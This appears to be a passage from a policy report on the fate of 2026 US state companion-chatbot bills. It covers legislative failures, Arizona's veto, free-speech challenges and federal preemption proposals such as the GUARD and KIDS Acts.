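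In Oklahoma, the House passed HB 3544, sponsored by a Democrat, and the Senate passed SB 1521, sponsored by a Republican. Neither bill passed the other chamber, so neither became law.

### Florida's Senate against its House speaker

SB 482, which Governor Ron DeSantis promoted as an "AI Bill of Rights", had more visible support than most chatbot bills that became law. It would have barred companion chatbot platforms from giving a minor an account without a parent's consent, and required regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Companies that failed to fix a violation within 45 days could have faced fines of $50,000, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026).

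No senator opposed Florida's SB 482 in committee. The full Senate passed it 35 to 2 on 4 March, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026). The House received it the next day and left it "in messages", the holding stage for bills that have arrived from the other chamber. It died there on 13 March. The House's own version, HB 1395, was assigned to four committees, and none took it up.

Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican like DeSantis, said that the federal government should handle AI, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights' as it remains halted* (2026). The White House had also contacted him to discourage the bill. Perez had been feuding with DeSantis since becoming speaker in 2025 (WLRN, 2026), which may have been a third motive. The public record does not show which motive mattered most.

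DeSantis tried again in a four-day special session in late April. The Senate passed a refiled version, SB 2-D, 37 to 1 on the first day (Costeines 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez told members that the House would deal only with congressional maps, and the bill died the next day in a House subcommittee.

House members never voted on the bill, so nobody knows how many of them agreed with Perez, though the case is usually described as a disagreement between the chambers. Perez controlled the agenda and stopped the bill twice alone.

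### Tennessee replaces two bills with studies

Tennessee's SB 1493 was among the harshest chatbot bills of 2026. The bill would have made it a Class A felony, the state's highest lettered class, to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide, provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, act as a companion or simulate a human being. An injured person could have claimed $150,000 without proving the amount of the loss. Read literally, the bill would have exposed the developers of almost any general assistant to prison.

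According to LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), the Senate replaced the bill's whole text on 23 April with a proposal for an advisory council to study AI and child safety. The same day, the House replaced the council with a study by the Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR), a state research body, and the Senate agreed. TACIR's report is due by 31 January 2027.

The same thing had happened to SB 1700 nine days earlier. As introduced, it barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot capable of encouraging self-harm, secrecy or sexual exchanges, much as California's vetoed AB 1064 would have done. It also required a reminder every 30 minutes, quarterly reports to the attorney general and parental consent before developers trained models on a child's conversations, and it allowed families to sue. The Senate replaced all of this with another TACIR study, and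 a further amendment removed the study's deadline, according to LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026).

The SB 1493 study may have some influence on the next round of bills, although a study can be a polite way to kill a bill, and one without a deadline looks especially like that. TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) commits the staff to interview the bill's sponsors, clinicians, chatbot companies and officials from states with similar laws, and to draft recommendations before the commission meets in January 2027. Sponsors could have the findings for that year's session. The SB 1700 study will not begin until the SB 1493 study is finished.

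### Private suits and age checks

Companies object to private lawsuits in almost every state, but it is hard to find a chatbot bill that died for that reason alone. In Washington, Aodhan Downey of the Computer & Communications Industry Association warned that the right to sue in HB 2225 would expose developers to "additional liability" (Sanford, 2026, *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*). Legislators passed the bill with a mild version of that right, which sets no minimum damages per violation.

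Leaving out private suits does not guarantee passage. Utah's HB 438 left enforcement to the attorney general, according to a March edition of Gluck and Fryc's tracker, and still failed. New York legislators dropped the right to sue from S 9051 and the bill passed, though it might have passed anyway. Tennessee's two bills both allowed private suits, but they also included a felony offense and a near-ban on chatbots for minors, either of which could have alarmed legislators more than the suits did.

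The evidence on age checks is similar. Florida's SB 1344, the clearest age-verification bill among these cases, died without a vote, while Colorado and Georgia enacted laws with weaker requirements to estimate age. Sponsors who expect a fight can choose weaker wording from the start, so counts of dead bills can miss some of the dispute's effect.

In his testimony on SB 5984, Pincus suggested that the ban on manipulative techniques protect every user, so that operators would not need to find out who is a minor. This would be good for privacy, but it would also regulate how companies treat adults, which many bills avoid.

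### Nebraska's LB 1185 died after its text became law

Going by Nebraska's records, LB 1185 failed. The Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee sent Eliot Bostar's bill to the floor on 18 February, but the full legislature never voted on it. On 17 April senators postponed it indefinitely, which formally ends a bill in Nebraska.

Its text advanced as part of LB 525, the farm data bill that the committee's chair, Mike Jacobson, had introduced for Governor Jim Pillen in January 2025. On 24 March, Jacobson offered an amendment that added Bostar's provisions to LB 525. Senators adopted the amendment 34 to 0 and advanced the bill 35 to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy bill amended to include AI protections, advanced*. The chatbot provisions were therefore in a bill that had the governor's backing and a chairman's sponsorship, and they did not have to compete for their own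 floor time.

The printed act, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), gives 14 April as the date of the governor's approval, although some trackers give 17 April. By the act's date, Bostar's text had been law for three days when his own bill, LB 1185, died. Sections 12 to 18 of the act have the same title as LB 1185, the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, and include all seven changes that the committee made to it. The act also requires operators to offer some account tools to parents of teenagers, "as appropriate based on relevant risks", so parents of a 15-year-old may get them even though the basic rule covers only children under 13.

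Tanya Storer spoke for Bostar's text on the floor that March day. Her own bill on frontier AI and child safety, LB 1083, also reached the floor and lapsed on the same date as LB 1185. Both bills are recorded as ending the same way, but only LB 1185's provisions became law, through another bill.

In *More Effective Than We Thought*, a study of Congress, Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) use the term "hitchhikers" for bills that become law as provisions of other bills. Counting them as successes makes lawmaking look more productive, and less dominated by senior members and by party. The Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research group, reports that more bills in Congress now become law inside other measures than on their own. Nobody has published a similar count for state chatbot bills, but the table shows that a bill's official status can be misleading.

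| Bill | Official fate | What happened to its original text |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Postponed indefinitely | Became law inside LB 525 |
| Washington SB 5984 | Returned to the Senate Rules Committee | Much the same policy became law in HB 2225 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 | Enacted | Replaced by a study |
| Tennessee SB 1700 | Enacted | Replaced by a study |
| Florida SB 482 | Died in the House | Refiled as SB 2-D, which also died |

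A researcher who used only the official status would get four of these five wrong. The errors go in both directions, so they partly cancel out in a national total, but they would badly distort a study of why particular bills fail.

### Lobbying or the calendar

LexisNexis found that passage rates are generally higher where sessions are shorter, although short sessions are a popular explanation for dead bills. Utah, with a 45-day session, passes more than half of its bills. Each chamber's pass rate varied by less than two percentage points over four two-year cycles. Bill subjects and lobbying campaigns change over eight years, so such steady rates suggest that habits and procedures determine how many bills survive.

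Session deadlines do not determine which bills die. In Washington's 2026 session, the same legislators considered many AI bills in the same 60 days, with much of the same industry opposition. By early March, Sanford reported, the chatbot bill and one on labelling AI-generated content were advancing, while bills on high-risk AI systems, algorithmic pricing and training data had stalled. Companies had also lobbied against the two advancing bills. These differed from the stalled bills because sponsors had modelled both on legislation that had passed in California, and the chatbot bill was also a priority for the governor.

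However, crowding and opposition are hard to separate. Washington passed about 18% of the bills introduced in 2026, according to *Legislatures Tackling Taxes and Data Centers* (Hebert, 2026). When time is that scarce, an opponent can stop a bill without winning the argument by making it look slow to pass, since leaders can take up easier bills instead.

If 80 of every 100 state bills fail, and 90 of every 100 chatbot bills do, then only about ten failures per 100 chatbot bills need an explanation beyond the usual reasons bills fail. Duplicate bills and the difficulty of new subjects probably account for some of those ten, and lobbying against chatbot bills could account for the rest. Lobbying is also one of the usual reasons that the other 80 fail.

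The influence of lobbying is much clearer in the bills that pass. NPR reported that technology companies were trying to write the rules so that some of their key products were exempt. Google, two business groups and a psychologist supported Nebraska's LB 1185, and no witness opposed it. *Prioritized Interests* (2019), a study of Congress, argues that committees favour bills whose supporters represent many different interests, regardless of those supporters' resources. The People-First bill had the support of more than 70 organisations, but few businesses, and failed in all seven states. That fits the study's argument, but it fits equally well with companies blocking a bill that would have cost them money.

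Florida's failure is the hardest to explain by a lack of time, because the House had the whole regular session to hear HB 1395 and did not. Industry opposition alone is not a convincing explanation either, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association had written to senators against SB 482 in January and only two of them voted no. Perez made the decision, and his stated reason matched the industry's preference for federal rules.

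In most other states, the person who made such a decision never had to explain it. When a committee chair does not schedule a hearing, there is no vote or statement on record, and no testimony from any lobbyist who asked for that result. Colorado's public record of lobbyists' positions on each bill partly fills this gap. With similar records from other states, researchers could check whether the chatbot bills that companies opposed died more often than those they ignored.

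## Vetoes, court challenges and federal preemption

After both chambers pass a bill, the governor can veto it, courts can block it, and federal law can override it. Few chatbot bills have failed at these late stages, and governors had vetoed only one by late August 2026. But these risks affect many more bills, because sponsors consider them when choosing the wording.

### Why Arizona's governor vetoed HB 2311

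Arizona's HB 2311 was a version of the company-backed text, and most of its duties, such as AI notices and crisis referrals, match those in Nebraska's law. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, legislators then added privacy rules, which make up about half of the final bill's 31 provisions.

Those rules would have barred operators from making users show identification or submit to a facial age estimate before using a chatbot, unless federal law expressly required it. Operators could still have checked ages in other ways, but they would have had to collect as little data as possible, delete it afterwards and keep it away from advertisers. Police would have needed a warrant to get it. Every April, operators would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they had destroyed or anonymised the data. In 2026, Colorado and New York instead required some operators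 to estimate or check ages.

The Arizona House passed the bill 43 to 13 in February. The Senate approved an amended version 28 to 0 on 11 June, but the House passed that version by only 35 to 20 the next day. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it on 19 June. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 40 votes in the House, five more than the bill received there in June.

According to the fact sheet's summary of her veto message, Hobbs raised three objections, all about enforcement rather than privacy. The table lists each objection with the clauses she most likely had in mind.

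| Hobbs's objection | Clauses in HB 2311 |
|---|---|
| Families could not sue | No private right of action, and nothing in the act could support one under another law |
| The bill limited damages to families | The greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator |
| The bill restricted the state's own cases | The attorney general could not use rules, guidance, enforcement actions or settlements to expand an operator's duties |

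It is unclear whether the $500,000 cap applied to actual damages or only to penalties. If it covered both, a company whose chatbot had harmed a dozen children would have owed at most $500,000 under the act. Attorneys general often settle cases by getting companies to do more than the law requires, such as adding parental controls. The act's unusual settlement clause would have prevented Arizona's attorney general from doing so.

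Hobbs's reasons for vetoing Arizona's bill were nearly the opposite of Governor Newsom's for vetoing California's AB 1064, which he considered too broad. Two other Democratic governors, Jared Polis in Colorado and Kathy Hochul in New York, signed laws that only the attorney general can enforce, so her veto does not show that Democratic governors insist on private lawsuits. Arizona's bill combined a $500,000 cap with a ban on private suits and tight limits on the attorney general. Nebraska's Republican governor signed a bill with the same cap. A sponsor who wants to reuse Arizona's text could probably remove the limits on the attorney general without losing much industry support.

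### Free speech challenges

Nobody appears to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the laws are constitutional, because most do not take effect until 2027 and industry groups often sue shortly before a law takes effect. For example, NetChoice, the trade association that opposed Hawaii's chatbot bill, sued Vermont in November over a children's design law that takes effect at the start of 2027. California's SB 243 is better evidence, because it had been in force for eleven months without a known challenge. Companies may also be reluctant to challenge a suicide prevention law while defending lawsuits over suicides.

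The closest precedents come from laws on social media and other AI products. They concern required notices, age checks and limits on what a system may produce, all of which also appear in chatbot laws.

**Required notices.** The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A state can generally require notices that are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial" if they serve a legitimate interest without an undue burden. Other compelled commercial speech usually faces a tougher test, in which the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The strictest test, which few laws survive, requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

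SB 243's notice that the user is talking to an AI is plainly factual, but the law also requires a more debatable notice that companion chatbots may not be appropriate for some minors. The California Legislature's July 2025 analysis describes this second notice, and the enacted law kept it in nearly the same words. An operator could argue that it is the state's opinion of its product. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* predicted that SB 243 and AB 56, a California law on social media warnings, might both draw compelled speech challenges.

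Of these laws, only California's AB 56 has been challenged in court so far, in October 2026, according to *'No 1st Amend exception for CA'* (Bilyk, 2026). NetChoice has also sued over warning labels in Minnesota and New York. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls that state's labels "state-scripted" messages that discourage people from using a service. A federal court has blocked a similar Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. States can reply that their labels repeat public health findings. That defence is harder to make for chatbots, on which there is much less research, but a notice that only tells users they are talking to an AI does not depend on it.

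Courts may become less tolerant even of laws that require dry disclosures. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to Lawfare, however, he reviewed it more strictly than courts have traditionally reviewed such rules and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, whose ruling would bind federal courts in California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Hawaii, five of the twelve states with companion chatbot laws.

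Opponents argue that age checks burden adults' speech. States respond by citing *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography websites, and they now cite it to defend age checks on other services too. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology blog Techdirt and strongly criticise the ruling, see it as a sign that approval of age checks is spreading beyond pornography. The ruling helps states with chatbot laws, but it binds only federal courts in Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee, none of which has a companion chatbot law.

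The Vermont case could matter more for how states draft bills. Vermont requires "proportionate" age assurance. According to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026), NetChoice complains that the state neither defines the term clearly nor protects a company that picks one method over another. Colorado's chatbot act, which refers to "commercially reasonable" methods, is open to the same complaint. A state can reduce the risk by listing acceptable methods in rules, and New York's second law does something similar by requiring an approved method. NetChoice's other objection, that age checks make websites collect sensitive data from everyone, would remain.

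Clauses that limit a chatbot's output are the most exposed to First Amendment challenges, because they depend on what the chatbot writes. States are on the firmest legal ground when they restrict sexual content, since the Supreme Court has long let them keep such material from minors. Their case for restricting violent content is weaker. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for children. A rule against simulating emotional dependence resembles the video game law more than it resembles laws that keep sexual material from minors.

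The states' best reply is probably that they are regulating how a product behaves. A chatbot that tells a child it is human is making a false statement on a company's behalf, and states may punish deceptive commercial claims. The reply is weaker for a chatbot that says it is a program but still tells the child it misses them. States can also cite the Florida judge in the Garcia case, who was not prepared to treat chatbot output as speech, though her ruling was provisional.

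Two of xAI's other lawsuits may test the question. In its suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, the company claims that building an AI model is itself expression (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*). It has also sued Minnesota over a ban on technology that creates fake nude images of real people (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*). Minnesota can point to an identifiable victim in each image, so a win for the state would not settle much about companion chatbots, but a loss would be worrying for every state that restricts AI output.

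When SB 243 passed an Assembly committee in July 2025, its author, Steve Padilla, raised possible constitutional problems, according to Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). The bill already had a severability clause, as did the People-First model bill from advocacy groups.

### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In May 2025, the US House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and systems for ten years. New York had enacted the first companion chatbot law 13 days earlier.

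The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared it would block her state's laws, negotiated with Ted Cruz of Texas to shorten it to five years. Their compromise exempted state laws on children's online safety unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI systems. Critics thought companies would use that condition to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

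President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one works through pressure:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list state laws that it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some broadband funds.
- White House advisers had to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, with child safety laws among the exceptions.

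The order's exception for child safety is narrower than many accounts suggest, because it applies to the draft legislation but not to the lawsuits or the list. Read strictly, the order would let the Justice Department sue over a chatbot law. But suing a state for protecting children from chatbots would be politically awkward, and legislators in both parties treated their bills as safe from the order.

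### The GUARD Act

Congress has also considered chatbot rules. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act in October 2025. The law firm Covington (2026) reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, and that it then had 17 cosponsors and was awaiting a vote by the full Senate.

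The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It would also require chatbots to disclose to users of all ages that they are not human and hold no professional credentials, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit self-harm or violence, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by the senator's office. As introduced, the bill required operators to verify every user's age with more than a typed birth date. Civil liberties groups objected to its broad language, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

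The original text would leave in place state laws that are at least as protective. But a federal ban would make many state rules redundant even without displacing them. For example, a three-hour reminder for 15-year-olds on a companion app has no purpose if the operator must block them from using it. State rules would still matter for general assistants, which the federal definition might not cover.

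### The SAFE Bots Act and the KIDS Act

The SAFE Bots Act is much closer to the state laws. Representatives Erin Houchin, a Republican, and Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, introduced it in December 2025. The bill would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI, give them crisis resources when they bring up suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and require operators to have policies on matters such as sexual material, gambling and drugs.

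The original version barred states from having their own laws on the matters it covered. Nearly every state chatbot law has clauses on disclosure and crisis referrals, which would have been at immediate risk of preemption.

House Republicans combined the bill with eleven others in the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. A committee approved the package 28 to 24 in March 2026, with every Democrat opposed, and preemption was one of the disputes, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. In June the committee's leaders agreed to let states pass stricter laws. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, described the new version as "a floor, not the ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The compromise also deleted a clause that let platforms consider technical feasibility when writing their harm policies. Cynthia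 Montoya had fought the same language in Colorado.

The House passed the package 267 to 117 on 29 June. It used a fast procedure that needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and the package cleared that threshold by eleven votes. The bill requires "reasonable policies" against certain harms, and it requires parental controls that extend to AI chatbots. Senators Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell opposed it because it lacks a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent harm to children. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the bill's knowledge standard would push platforms towards checking ages even though the text does not require it. Trade groups make the same argument against state bills.

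On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill on AI toys, two on chatbots (the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act), and the Kids Online Safety Act, which includes a duty of care, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative design and ban advertising to minors through chatbots. Senators removed its private right of action before approving it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). Such clauses are also hard to keep in most state legislatures.

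### Proposals to preempt AI laws more broadly

Other federal proposals would displace state AI laws in general. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and a law against unauthorised digital replicas if Congress would block state AI laws. Child safety was therefore part of an offer to secure preemption as well as an exception to it.

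The table shows how the main measures would treat state chatbot laws and the last significant step each took.

| Measure | Effect on state chatbot laws | Last significant step |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Would have suspended most of them for ten years | Senate removed it, July 2025 |
| December 2025 order | No direct effect; exempts child safety from the preemption it asks Congress for | Signed |
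| GUARD Act | Keeps laws at least as protective | Senate committee approval, April 2026 |
| KIDS Act, with the SAFE Bots Act | Allows stricter laws | Passed the House, June 2026 |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Suspends state laws on AI development for three years | Published as a draft, June 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Would override state AI laws | Reported in September 2026 |

The draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, threatens frontier AI safety laws more than chatbot laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes it as targeting rules on how companies develop AI, while most chatbot laws regulate the companies that offer products to the public. A company could still argue that a rule against sexual or manipulative replies regulates development because it forces the company to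 retrain its model.

The September draft is harder to assess because whether state chatbot laws survived would depend on the exceptions negotiators agreed on. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. One national rule would appeal to companies. ITIF warned in August that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork that complicates compliance while doing little for children.

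### Did federal pressure slow the bills or steer them?

The best evidence that the order slowed state chatbot bills comes from Florida and Utah, where the White House discouraged SB 482 and HB 286. However, both bills went well beyond chatbots, and administration officials do not appear to have publicly opposed any state bill that dealt only with chatbots. Florida's House speaker may also have had his own reasons for blocking SB 482. Some sponsors may have quietly dropped ideas after the order without introducing a bill, which would leave no record.

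State legislation shows little sign of slowing. Legislators introduced more chatbot bills in 2026 than in 2025, and ten states adopted their first companion chatbot law after Trump signed the order. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against. Illinois enacted a frontier AI safety law, which the child safety exception did not cover.

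The evidence for steering is stronger but mostly circumstantial. MultiState argues that the exception cleared the way for both parties, which fits the near-even split between Republican and Democratic sponsors only months after a Republican president had attacked state AI laws. Four Republican-controlled states enacted chatbot laws in 2026, while the frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah all failed. Those bills also had child safety sections, so a claim to the exception was not enough to get them passed.

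Trump's order came too late to explain why legislators first chose to regulate chatbots. Washington State's technology agency presented a definition of companion chatbots in October 2025, two months before the order, and Newsom promised another California bill for 2026 that same month. Broad AI bills had also been failing throughout 2025, before the order was signed. The exemption in Blackburn's compromise predates these plans, but the Senate dropped it within days, and no sponsor is known to have cited it as a reason for a chatbot bill.

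The exception therefore probably mattered most to legislators, mainly in Republican states, who already wanted to act and needed to reassure colleagues worried about defying the White House. Democratic legislators in Washington or Oregon had less reason to care what the president thought, and they passed stricter laws than Idaho or Nebraska did. Clearer evidence of its effect would be a state where sponsors rewrote a general AI bill as a chatbot bill soon after 11 December and gave the order as their reason.

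The federal position may change again during the 2027 sessions. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) forecasts that the November midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state AI laws but could lead to a federal standard. Sponsors drafting bills for January have to decide how much effort to put into rules that Congress might preempt. So far, federal proposals have left child safety to the states more often than any other subject.
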